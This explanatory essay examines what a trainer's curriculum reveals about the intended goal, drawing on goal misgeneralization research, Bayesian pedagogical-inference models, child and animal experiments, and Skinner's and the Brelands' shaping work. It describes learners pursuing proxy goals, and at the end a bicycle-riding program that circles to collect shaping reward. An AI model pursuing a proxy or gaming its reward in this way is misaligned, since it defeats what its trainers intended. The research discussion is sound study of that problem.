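# What a trainer's choice of curriculum reveals about the goal being taught

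## What is a curriculum, and what could it tell a learner about the goal?

A curriculum is the set of tasks a trainer gives a learner to practise, together with their order, their proportions and whatever the trainer leaves out. The learner can be a pupil, an animal or a computer program. Machine-learning researchers have designed curricula since the early 1990s, mostly to speed up learning or to make a hard task learnable. But a choice of tasks can also reveal the trainer's goal. A pupil whose teacher sets fifty problems on fractions and none on geometry can guess what the exam will cover without being told. The question is how far a learner can rely on such guesses, and when they will be wrong.

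### Training by reward

Suppose a woman wants her dog to fetch her slippers. Every evening she gives the command, and she gives the dog a biscuit if it comes back with the slippers. Each errand is a training task, meaning one problem, maze, prompt or environment on which the learner practises (papers also say "level" or "source task"). Her rule for giving biscuits is the reward function, which scores outcomes and so defines what counts as success. The dog's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, such as which rooms to search and what to pick up there. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, adjusts a program's policy so that actions that led to high scores become more frequent. The intended goal is what the trainer wants the learner to pursue after training, which here is bringing the slippers from wherever they are.

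Now suppose the slippers are by the front door every evening. A dog that has learned to fetch whatever is by the door will earn every biscuit. "Fetch whatever is by the door" is then a proxy goal, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended one on the training tasks. The owner could expose it by putting boots by the door and the slippers under the bed. That would be a distinguishing task, a task on which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended one.

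*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction exact, using the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". A maze fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so practice in such a maze can never count against the proxy. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that heads for the corner scores below the best achievable score, and the difference is its regret. If the mouse still heads for the corner after training, the result is goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a proxy goal in new situations even though training rewarded the intended goal.

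### What the trainer supplies

The dog's owner does more than give out biscuits. She also decides where to hide the slippers, how often to use each hiding place, what order to use them in, and which places never to use. Developers of language models make the same decisions on a larger scale, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the model of that name, describes each of them for the stage of training by reward.

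The feedback differs from task to task. When the model has to summarise a document in a prescribed data format, it is rewarded only if the output matches the format exactly. For simplicity, the developers gave no reward for the content. A user who asks for such a summary presumably also wants it to be accurate, so on these tasks the reward function already leaves out part of any likely intended goal.

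The developers selected tasks from pools in many domains, among them 690 simulated office jobs such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, about a thousand banking conversations, and 46,000 instruction-following exercises. Before reinforcement learning began, they tested the model on all the tasks and removed those it solved on every attempt. They kept the mix of domains the same in every batch of training data and ordered the tasks from easy to hard. To do this, they sampled tasks within each domain around a target pass rate, the share of attempts the model gets right, and steadily lowered the target during training. When progress levelled off, they measured the pass rates again and built a new curriculum.

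Omissions are harder to list, since trainers mostly write down what they include. The Nemotron developers dropped some tasks because the model had mastered them. Other tasks are missing because nobody thought of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) begins with an example of such an oversight. Alice, an engineer, writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross lawns and dirt paths. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava, and her reward function gives it an arbitrary score.

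### Belief in a goal after training

A learner that wanted to use everything the trainer supplied could combine it in one formula:

P(g | T, f) ∝ P(g) × P(f | g, T) × P(T | g)

Here g is a candidate goal, T is the curriculum, f is the feedback on its tasks, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Belief in a goal after training is proportional to the belief in it beforehand (the prior), times the probability of the feedback given the goal and the tasks, times the probability of the tasks given the goal. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence. The evidence here is the tasks and the feedback together, and its probability is the probability of the tasks times the probability of that feedback on them.

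Suppose the owner now hides the slippers in a different room each evening and never asks for anything else. The dog can't tell from the biscuits whether she wants slippers or footwear of any kind, because she would give a biscuit for slippers in either case. The middle factor is therefore the same for both goals. The last factor differs, because an owner who wanted any footwear would probably have hidden a boot at some point, so a long run of evenings without boots favours slippers.

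How strongly it favours them depends on how the owner chooses her tasks, which the formula does not specify. In the earlier example, the slippers stand by the front door every evening. A careful owner would have moved the slippers around if she wanted the dog to fetch them, or put different objects by the door if she wanted it to fetch whatever was there. She would be unlikely to choose the actual curriculum under either goal, so it mainly suggests that the owner was not thinking about the dog's education.

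A literal learner uses the content of each example or task but ignores why the trainer chose it, which means leaving out the last factor, P(T | g). This is correct only if the trainer chose the tasks without regard to the goal. P(T | g) is then the same for every candidate goal, so it cancels when the learner scales its beliefs to sum to one. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, call the corresponding case in concept learning weak sampling, where examples are drawn at random and the concept only determines their labels. A pedagogical learner keeps the factor and sets its value by assuming that a helpful teacher chose the examples or tasks.

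Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that watches a person walk to work out whether grass is permitted, already knowing that pavement is. A person who only wants to arrive is equally likely to take either surface if both are allowed, whereas a person who is teaching the robot will walk on the grass whenever it is allowed. So when the person keeps to the pavement, a literal robot treats this as weak evidence that grass is forbidden, and a pedagogical robot treats it as much stronger evidence. Milli and Dragan discuss the choice of a demonstration, but the same reasoning can apply to the choice of a task.

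Even an elaborate method for inferring goals can leave out why the trainer chose the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about her wishes, not as their definition. The probability it assigns to a candidate for the true reward is proportional to the prior times the probability that Alice would have written this reward function, given the candidate and the training environment. Where there is no lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, and cautious planning leads it to avoid lava. But the calculation takes the training environment as given. The robot's inference doesn't account for why Alice's tests contained no lava, although it matters whether she judged lava irrelevant or forgot about it.

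The last factor, P(T | g), also covers the order of the tasks. If a trainer picks tasks one at a time, it becomes a product with one term for each choice, and each term depends on the tasks and feedback so far. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) points out that an ordinary Bayesian learner multiplies its beliefs by fixed likelihoods, so the order of the examples doesn't change the result. In the paper's cooperative version, the teacher and the learner recompute the likelihoods after every example, so the same examples in a different order can leave the learner with a different belief.

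### Evidence, cause and limit

In all of this the curriculum serves as evidence, something that a learner may reason about. Children seem to use teaching in that way: in experiments by Bonawitz and colleagues, which *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* summarises, children who had watched a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function and left its others undiscovered. (A later experiment with preschoolers, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, found this narrowing only where a demonstration came before the instruction.)

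A curriculum also changes learners directly, even if they don't reason about it, much as a season of hill running changes a runner's legs. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, for example, more diverse training tasks make training more likely to favour reasoning aimed at the reward itself over behaviour that earns reward without any thought of it.

A curriculum also limits which goals training can distinguish. If the cheese is in the top-left corner of every maze, the mouse will get the same scores whether its goal is to reach the cheese or the corner, however long it practises.

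The limit applies to the middle factor of the formula, which can't distinguish between goals that predict the same feedback on every task. The last factor accounts for the choice of tasks, which can sometimes provide evidence for one of those goals over another, as the missing boots did. The formula doesn't include the causal role, because it describes what a learner ought to believe, and training by reward changes a policy whether or not anything like a belief changes with it. The roles are easy to confuse when judging only from behavior. A learner that pursues the intended goal after a well-chosen curriculum may have worked out the trainer's purpose, or the distinguishing tasks may have trained the alternatives out of it.

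### Curricula built for speed

Most machine-learning research on curricula is about their causal role. It picks tasks to speed up or improve learning, and the learner makes no inference about why they were chosen. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, note a precedent in animal training called shaping, which makes a behaviour learnable by rewarding successive approximations to it or adding intermediate rewards. They date the first uses with artificial learners to the early 1990s, citing Elman's work on grammar learning (1993) and Sanger's on robot control (1994). In 2009, Bengio and colleagues showed that sorting training examples from simple to complex can improve both learning speed and generalisation.

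Narvekar and colleagues illustrate a curriculum with Quick Chess, a series of small games that prepares children for full chess. The first game has only pawns, on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and the new objective of keeping it alive. A child who assumed that the first game had the same goal as full chess would conclude that chess is about promoting pawns.

The survey lists four ways to measure whether a curriculum has worked: how soon the learner reaches a set score on the final task, its score on that task at the start, its score at the end, and how much reward it collects along the way compared with a learner that had no curriculum. All four depend on scores in the final task, so if that task does not distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, none of them would show that the learner had learned the proxy.

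Current work has the same aim. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) score a curriculum by the learner's expected performance at the end of training, summed over all tasks, with each task weighted by its importance. Those weights express the trainer's goal, and only the procedure that picks the tasks uses them. The equations represent the learner as a policy that training on a task turns, with some probability, into another policy. Common rules for picking tasks favour those that are unfamiliar to the learner, those of intermediate difficulty, or those on which it has recently improved. Pappalardo and colleagues add a language model's estimate of which tasks will help with others later. On 256 goals in the game Craftax, the gains were largest when only a single target task counted, so that the trainer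 attached no importance in itself to most of what the learner practised.

Tasks of intermediate difficulty are useful for training because tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails carry little information about how to change the policy. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments that start at the difficulty where the model succeeds half the time.

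The case for a fixed order is weaker. Easy-to-hard is a common default for language models, but Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found that no fixed schedule was best in every setting. With a small model, easy-to-hard training did better than random order on Sudoku (an accuracy of 0.205 against 0.164) but worse on programming problems (0.580 against 0.607), and a blend of the two did best on grade-school-style mathematics. Ding and Ye attribute the difference to whether practice on hard problems also lowers the error on easy ones, as it did for Sudoku. The term "curriculum learning" is also used loosely. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 strategies from 90 papers on language processing and found that strategies with this name often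 have different objectives.

A learner that asked why it was given its tasks could easily misread a curriculum of this kind, because difficulty-based rules select tasks mostly by what the learner can already do. The model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* lost its easiest tasks because it had mastered them, so it would be wrong to conclude that its developers had no interest in those tasks. A learner can also infer almost nothing about the goal from an easy-to-hard order that developers use by default, whatever they are teaching. The range of domains is more informative. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a later model in the series, lists safety, office work, software engineering and search among its training environments, presumably because the developers want the model to be good at them.

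Even the difficulty filter reveals something about the goal. Pass rates depend on the reward function, so the filter keeps only tasks that the model has sometimes failed by the trainer's standard. If the obvious answer to such a task looks right every time, the task's presence in the curriculum hints that the trainer wants something else.

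## How can a learner infer a goal from the tasks it is given?

A learner that treats its curriculum as evidence of the trainer's goal needs a value for P(T | g), the probability that a trainer with goal g would set the tasks T. This value depends on how the trainer picks tasks, which the learner has to assume. Under different assumptions, the same tasks can leave the learner undecided about the goal or nearly certain of it.

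### Three red toys

Suppose a playroom holds seven toys, four of them red. Three times, a trainer points to a red toy and tells a robot to put it in a box. The goal is either "box red toys" or "box all toys", and the robot initially gives each a probability of 50%. Boxing a red toy is right under both goals, so any evidence about which goal is meant has to come from the trainer's choice of objects.

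A literal learner assumes weak sampling, meaning that the trainer picks objects without regard to the goal. Under this assumption, the robot's belief in "red toys" stays at 50%.

Under strong sampling, the trainer draws each object at random from those that fit the goal. If the goal is "red toys", every draw is red. If it is "all toys", each draw has a 4 in 7 chance of being red, so three red draws in a row (with repeats allowed) have a probability of (4/7)³, or 0.187. After three red draws, the learner's belief in "red toys" rises to 1/(1 + 0.187), or 84%.

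Strong sampling always favours the narrowest goal that fits, because a goal with few fitting examples gives each of them a higher probability. The effect grows with the number of examples, so after a single red toy the belief would be only 64%. People seem to treat new words this way. Shafto and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum in which children and adults applied a new word more broadly after one example than after three.

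Under pedagogical sampling, the trainer chooses objects to help the robot find the goal. A helpful trainer who wanted all the toys boxed would try to include one that isn't red. If she would do so nine times in ten, the probability of her choosing three red toys under "all toys" is only 0.1, and the robot's belief in "red toys" is 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%.

### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

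The "nine times in ten" is a guess about the trainer. In 2008 Shafto and Goodman proposed a way to calculate such numbers, which Shafto and colleagues later developed and tested. They wrote it for concepts and examples. For goals and tasks, the two equations are:

P_teacher(T | g) ∝ P_learner(g | T)^α

P_learner(g | T) ∝ P_teacher(T | g) × P(g)

In the first equation, the teacher favours tasks that would give the learner a strong belief in the right goal. The second equation is Bayes' theorem, where the probability of the tasks given each goal comes from how the teacher tends to choose. Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so the usual method is to start with a teacher who chooses at random, work out what a learner would believe, work out what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the results stop changing.

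The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most convincing tasks. When α is very large, the teacher uses only the best ones, and when it is zero, the teacher picks evenly among all the tasks that fit the goal, so random choice is a special case of the model. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, which makes the teacher choose each task in proportion to how strongly the learner would believe in the goal after seeing it. They prefer this to always choosing the single best example, because that stricter rule can fail when the teacher is wrong about what the learner believes.

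The playroom example shows the effect of α. Three draws from the seven toys can produce 343 sequences, of which 64 are all red. A learner who assumes random draws gives "all toys" a probability of 16% after an all-red sequence and 100% after any other. When α is 1, a teacher of "all toys" weights the sequences by those probabilities and picks an all-red one only 3.5% of the time. A learner who expects such a teacher is 97% confident in "red toys" after seeing three red toys, compared with 84% when α is zero. The trainer who includes another colour nine times in ten corresponds to an α of about 0.4.

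Further rounds of the calculation push the belief towards certainty. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) describes the same pattern with two concepts and an example that could fit either. If one concept has a clearer example, a cooperative teacher uses that example to teach it, so the learner can take the ambiguous example to mean the other concept. In *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017), Yang, Yu and colleagues propose an index of how well a teacher and a learner communicate, which is the probability that the learner infers the right concept, averaged over all the concepts. In the playroom, the index is 0.84 when the trainer draws tasks at random and the robot knows it, and it approaches 1 as the two reason about each other.

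### Why the equations have several solutions

Because the equations refer to each other, more than one pair of teacher and learner strategies can satisfy them. Suppose a round maze and a square maze are equally good for teaching a mouse to find cheese, and equally good for teaching it to go to the corner. A teacher could always use the round maze for "cheese" and the square one for "corner", and a learner who expected this would always be right. The reverse code works just as well. A teacher who picks a maze at random and a learner who infers nothing from the choice also satisfy both equations.

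The starting point determines which solution the calculation reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling, which leaves the two mazes uninformative. Yang and colleagues point out that if all concepts and all examples are equally likely beforehand, the calculation only rescales the rows and columns of the table of starting probabilities. The teacher and the learner therefore need the same table, or an equivalent one, to understand each other.

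Neural networks trained together as teacher and student can settle on an arbitrary code. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one network to teach rectangles by picking two points and another to guess the rectangle from them. When they trained the two together, the student guessed well, but the points had no clear relation to the rectangle. When they first trained the student on random points from inside rectangles, and then trained the teacher to suit that fixed student, the teacher picked points close to opposite corners. When they trained the student first but then let both networks adapt, the points became obscure again. A learner that had not taken part in the joint training would be unlikely to decode such a curriculum, even if it worked well for the original student.

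### Tests on people

People also choose corners when they teach rectangles. In the first experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 73 undergraduates played a game in which a learner has to guess a rectangle on a board from points marked as inside or outside it. Eighteen of them began as teachers, who saw the rectangles and clicked on points to help an imagined learner. When they chose points inside the rectangle, 87% of the clicks were in the corners and 13% were elsewhere in it, after adjusting for area. When they chose points outside it, 97% were in the band nearest the edge. Random choice would have spread the points evenly.

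The learners' guesses matched these habits. When the experimenters said that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, participants tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners. A comparison group of 29, who picked their own points and learned whether each was inside, did not show this tendency. A learner who trusts the teacher can make a strong guess from two points, whereas being certain of the rectangle takes six well-placed points, which random draws could take a very long time to produce.

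This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a teacher, because the group without one also saw different points. A second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of what people were told about them. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 "widgets", lines of 8 to 22 millimetres with most near the middle of the range, and chose three to teach someone else what lengths widgets have. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely other lines were to be widgets. Some saw sets that the teachers had chosen and others saw random sets. Within each group, the experimenters told some people that a teacher had chosen the set and others that it was random.

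People who believed that a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths. People who saw a teacher's set but thought it was random accepted the widest range. The teachers had deliberately included extremes, and a person who took those extremes for chance draws would conclude that widgets vary a great deal. People who saw random lines but thought a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range. The model predicted the order of all four groups. A learner given a curriculum can therefore infer too narrow a goal if it trusts a careless trainer, or too broad a goal if it fails to trust a careful one.

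The third experiment comes closest to the problem of the red toys, because it included evidence that fitted two answers equally well. Eighty-six students had to work out how three features of an object caused one another. In one case, someone switched on feature 1 twice, and all three features came on both times. Feature 1 might cause the other two directly, or there might be a chain in which it causes feature 2, which causes feature 3. A teacher trying to show the chain would have switched on feature 2 as well, to show that feature 3 follows. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the actions favoured the direct structure, as the model predicts. Those who believed the person was exploring showed no significant preference.

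The model has weaker support in harder cases. When the evidence included a surprising event, such as a cause that failed to work once, students drew the predicted conclusions only if they had first played the teacher. Knowing that a teacher had chosen the evidence was not enough. A similar difference appeared in the rectangle game when one point was inside the rectangle and the other outside. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught can remember what they chose for each concept, so they don't have to work out the teacher's reasoning from scratch.

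### A program that expects help

Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked whether a program could also gain from assuming that its examples were chosen to be helpful. People who thought helpful examples were random made broader guesses, which Ouyang and Frank count as a loss of performance. Most learning algorithms likewise treat examples as random draws, even when a person has chosen them.

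The researchers first studied how people teach a moderately complex rule. They recruited 40 online workers and used the data from 39. Each worker wrote example strings for four rules: three or more letters "a" and nothing else, a five-digit postcode, any string ending in "s", and any string in square brackets. The workers could give as many examples as they liked. They gave between 1 and 13, and mislabelled 6.6% of them. They often paired a string that fitted the rule with a near miss, such as 12345 followed by 1234. These pairs formed clusters of similar strings that chance would not explain. Of these clusters, 102 began with a string that fitted the rule and 28 with one that didn't.

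Ouyang and Frank then built two learners. The literal learner assumes weak sampling and starts with a preference for short rules. The pedagogical learner has the same preference but expects the teacher to pick examples that would lead the literal learner to the right rule. It applies this reasoning only once, instead of repeating it until the numbers stop changing.

Given the workers' examples, the pedagogical learner usually assigned a higher probability to the correct rule than the literal learner did, and it never did noticeably worse. In one of the most favourable settings, it reached 0.8 and the literal learner reached 0.25. With only three candidate rules, 0.25 is worse than an even guess, probably because of the preference for short rules. The two learners did equally well when α was 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used, and the pedagogical learner's gains came at higher values.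 Ouyang and Frank suggest that human teachers may be more selective than an α of 1 implies.

The test was a proof of concept. Weighing every possible rule is hard even for the literal learner, so Ouyang and Frank kept the list of rules short. Going through every set of examples a teacher might give was also impractical, so the program considered only sets that people had written. Ouyang and Frank also suspect that mislabelled examples would do more damage to a learner that expects help than to a literal one.

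### What a teacher leaves out

The robot in the playroom learned something from the absence of a blue toy. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) studies the same kind of inference in young children. It considers a toy with many parts and an unknown number of functions. If someone tries parts at random and one of them squeaks, the learner has no new evidence about the untried parts. But a knowledgeable teacher who wanted the learner to understand the toy would demonstrate everything it does, so if she shows only one function, the learner should conclude that there are no others.

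To test this, the experimenters built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror that reversed the viewer's face. Eighty-five children aged four and five took part at a museum. In the teaching condition, the experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same but broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third condition, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. In the fourth, she only showed the toy. She then encouraged all the children to figure out how the toy worked.

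| Condition | Play time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted teaching | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children in the teaching condition spent 68% of their play time on the squeaker, compared with 53% after an interruption and 38% after an accident. The interrupted condition is the most informative comparison because those children saw the same demonstration from the same friendly, knowledgeable adult, but the interruption gave them another explanation for why she showed only one function.

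A second experiment, with 64 children, varied whom the adult was teaching. Children she taught directly found 0.50 of the other functions on average. Those who overheard her teach another child explored nearly as little, finding 0.75, while those who overheard her teach their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the model, in which a good teacher fits the demonstration to what the pupil already believes, so an onlooker can draw the same conclusions only if the two have similar beliefs. They concede that the children may have paid less attention to a lesson for a parent, although the children learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both cases.

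The children in the teaching condition reasoned sensibly but reached a false conclusion because the experimenter had deliberately withheld three functions. The same could happen to a learner whose trainer ran out of time or didn't think of certain tasks.

A learner could also infer a goal when the trainer isn't teaching. *Learning from others* (Shafto, Goodman and Frank, 2012) distinguishes actions meant to teach from actions meant to bring about a result. If Tim loves squeaking and makes his toy squeak, he reveals nothing about its other functions. But an action meant only to bring about a result can still be informative. Suppose Bob, who knows how his box works, presses two buttons at once to turn on a light. The physical evidence leaves three possibilities equally likely: one button works alone, the other works alone, or the light needs both. If either button alone were enough, Bob could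 have pressed just that one. If he is equally likely to choose any action that would work, the probability that both buttons are needed rises from a third to a half. If he is teaching, it rises much further.

Many training tasks reveal something the trainer wants but are only weak evidence about what else she might want. If an owner sends her dog for her slippers every evening because her feet are cold, the dog can infer that she wants slippers. The fact that she never asks for boots is weak evidence about whether she would want them on another occasion.

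### Tasks that arrive one at a time

So far the learner has received all its evidence at once, but a trainer usually sets tasks in sequence and can adjust them as it goes. Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference, the model by Wang and colleagues in which the order of examples matters, repeats Shafto and Goodman's calculation in every round. The teacher and the learner each keep a table with a row for every example and a column for every hypothesis. At the start of a round, each rescales its table until every row sums to one and the column totals are proportional to the learner's current beliefs. The teacher then draws an example at random, weighted by the column for the true hypothesis, and the row for that example becomes the learner's new beliefs. Because both make the same calculation, the teacher always knows what the learner believes.

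Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has possible destinations in its two top corners. The teacher starts in the middle column and knows that the destination is on the left. Going left and going up are equally good first moves, so a teacher who only wants to get there is equally likely to choose either. The cooperative teacher favours going left, because going up would fit both destinations. If each extra step halves the value of arriving, the formulas give a 53% chance of going left and a 33% chance of going up.

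Their main theorem is that the learner's belief converges on the true hypothesis. It holds if the learner gives the truth some probability at the start, if no two hypotheses have proportional columns, and if every example has at least a small probability under every hypothesis. The playroom breaks the last condition, since a trainer who wants only red toys boxed would never ask for a blue one. Allowing for an occasional slip would repair that. A second theorem gives the speed. If θₖ is the belief in the truth after k rounds, then on average

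(1/k) × log[θₖ / (1 − θₖ)] → R

so the odds in favour of the truth grow exponentially, at a rate R. The rate depends on the rival hypothesis that is hardest to distinguish from the truth, and its formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

An ordinary Bayesian learner, whose teacher draws examples from a fixed distribution, also converges, at a rate of the same form. Simulations by Wang and colleagues strongly suggest that cooperation is faster, though they did not prove it. On randomly generated tables, the cooperative pair had the higher rate on average and in most cases. For square tables with more than 17 rows, it had the higher rate in all 100 million sampled at each size. It also did better over the first 5 and the first 30 rounds, which matters more to a learner with a short curriculum.

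This faster learning is reliable only if the teacher knows the learner's starting beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian learner reaches the truth from any starting beliefs that don't rule it out, but a cooperative learner can become certain of the wrong hypothesis if its starting beliefs differ from what the teacher assumes. Once the teacher estimates that the learner is nearly certain of the truth, it chooses examples almost uniformly at random, because it has little left to explain. The real learner may still be undecided, yet it keeps treating each example as a deliberate choice. Wang and colleagues prove that such a learner, given uniformly random examples, ends up certain of one hypothesis or another, and that its probability of settling on the truth is only as high as its average belief in the truth when the random examples began.

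Small differences between the learner's starting beliefs and what the teacher assumes they are seem to do limited damage. Wang and colleagues conjecture, from simulations with three and four hypotheses, that if the two are within ε of each other, the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε/p, where p is the probability the teacher assumes the learner initially gives the truth. If ε is 0.05 and p is 0.25, the learner would succeed at least 80% of the time. The bound is weakest when the teacher assumes the learner finds the truth improbable, which is also when the learner most needs teaching.

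A teacher can reduce the mismatch by finding out what the learner believes. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) give the example of a pupil who answers that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5. The pupil has apparently applied the rule for adding fractions, and needs multiplication problems with equal denominators. Another pupil might make the opposite mistake and need practice in addition. Their program, ATOM, infers the starting beliefs that best explain a student's guesses and chooses the next example accordingly. It taught simulated students fractions, English past tenses and simple functions more efficiently than a version of the standard model that guessed the student's starting beliefs once and never revised them. Ross and Andreas tested human students only on functions, where ATOM did better than examples picked at random.

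## What happens when early training tasks reward something other than the goal?

A person teaching someone which rectangle she has in mind can mark a point inside it straight away, and every example she gives is true of that rectangle. Animal trainers often can't start with an example of the goal. If the animal has never shown the goal behaviour, a trainer who rewards only that behaviour may wait days without giving a reward, so she starts by rewarding something else.

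### Skinner's pigeon

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the standard procedure in *Shaping and Maintaining Operant Behavior*, a chapter of his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*. To get a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its box, the trainer first feeds the bird whenever it turns slightly towards the spot. Once it turns that way often, she feeds it only when it moves a little towards the spot. Next she feeds it only for positions closer and closer to the spot, then only for moving its head forward, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. According to Skinner, a bird that is used to the box and the food tray usually learns this in two or three minutes.

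In his explanation, the curriculum acts purely as a cause of the pigeon's behaviour, and the pigeon doesn't have to infer anything. Feeding the bird for turning towards the spot makes it turn that way more often. A bird that often faces the spot will sooner or later step towards it, and the trainer can reward that step at the next stage.

The same curriculum is confusing as evidence of the trainer's goal, because every stage but the last rewards behaviour that isn't the goal. A learner that took the first stage at face value would conclude that the trainer wants it to face the wall. More feedings don't help if the learner looks for what all the rewarded moments have in common. A bird that walks up to the spot or pecks it is also facing it, so the common element is facing the spot, which is the roughest approximation of the goal.

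A learner would do better to notice which behaviors no longer earn food. If the trainer only wanted the bird to face the spot, she would have had no reason to stop rewarding that. Each time she tightens the requirement, the goals the bird was already meeting become less likely, and the goals further along become more likely. To reason this way, the learner has to assume that the feedback depends on the stage of training as well as on the goal. If it assumes one fixed rule throughout, it can't explain why a turn earned food in the first minute and nothing in the second.

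The direction of change still doesn't show where the series will end. A trainer who feeds the bird for standing near the spot might eventually want it to stand there, peck once or peck fifty times. If the requirement stays the same for a long time, that is some evidence that it is the final one, but the trainer may also be waiting for the bird to become steadier before she asks for more.

### What an easy start reveals

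Skinner's trainer starts by rewarding turns because the probability of a peck is very low at first, and sometimes zero. Her choice of first stage therefore depends on both what she thinks the bird can do and what she wants from it.

Suppose a bird considers it equally likely that its trainer wants it to face a spot or to peck it. If she wants it to face the spot, she will reward turns from the start. If she wants pecks, she will reward turns first only if she thinks the bird isn't ready to peck. If the bird is 90% sure that a trainer who wants pecks would think this, a first stage of turning raises its belief in "face the spot" from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. If it is only 20% sure, the belief rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. The inference depends on the trainer's estimate of the bird's ability, which may be wrong. A bird that can already peck, and assumes the trainer knows this, will treat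 an easy first stage as much stronger evidence for "face the spot" than it is.

The same problem affects later stages. Skinner describes feeding a pigeon for every tenth response, then every fiftieth, and eventually every hundredth, a ratio the experimenter could not have used at the beginning. He compares this to piecework, where an employer may demand more units for the same pay once a worker gets faster. The worker can't tell from the new quota whether the employer always wanted that much or has only just noticed it is possible.

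Sometimes a series of rewards has a clear direction that nobody intended. In another of Skinner's examples, a busy mother doesn't answer her three-year-old's quiet requests but does reply when the child speaks louder. She gets used to the new volume and then answers only still louder calls. A child who extrapolated from this would conclude that she wants to be shouted at. Extrapolating from rewards reveals the trainer's goal only if the trainer is choosing the stages with a goal in mind.

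### Instinctive drift

Even a well-planned series of training tasks can fail. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, trained animals commercially for zoos, shop displays and television. By the time they published an account of their failures, *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they had worked with more than 6,000 animals from 38 species.

The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a display. They first fed it for picking up a coin, which it learned easily. They then required it to drop the coin into the box, but it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When they required two coins for each reward, it spent up to several minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave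 up on the display.

Pigs did better at first. The Brelands started them with a single large wooden coin close to a "piggy bank" and worked up to four or five coins per reward. The pigs carried the coins quickly and neatly for weeks or months. Then pig after pig began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands first suspected the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making them hungrier strengthened the behaviour.

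Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that an animal with strong instincts close to the trained behaviour gradually reverts to them, even when this takes more effort and delays the reward. They called this "instinctive drift". They blamed their failures on assumptions they had brought from the laboratory, including that an animal arrives as a blank slate and that a trainer can attach any response to any stimulus about equally easily.

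These are case reports without control groups, and the Brelands selected them from a larger number of failures. But the same problem appeared in one pig after another, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The curriculum is also hard to blame for misleading the pigs about the goal, because they had already mastered the final stage. Their later behavior depended on the tendencies they brought to the training as well as on what the trainers rewarded.

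Early stages can also hide this kind of trouble. The Brelands taught chickens to peck capsules off a slide, starting with capsules that lay still. Most chickens mastered the whole routine, but at least a fifth failed, and the problem almost always appeared only once the capsules began to roll. These birds grabbed the capsules, dragged them into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Other chickens learned to swing a toy baseball bat by pulling a loop from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds chased the ball all over the field. The cage had kept the ball out of reach, so practice inside it could not have revealed this behavior.

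### Bonuses for progress

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" mostly means adding intermediate rewards to a task that otherwise stays the same. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward for the part of each circle that led towards the goal, about half, and received no penalty for the rest.

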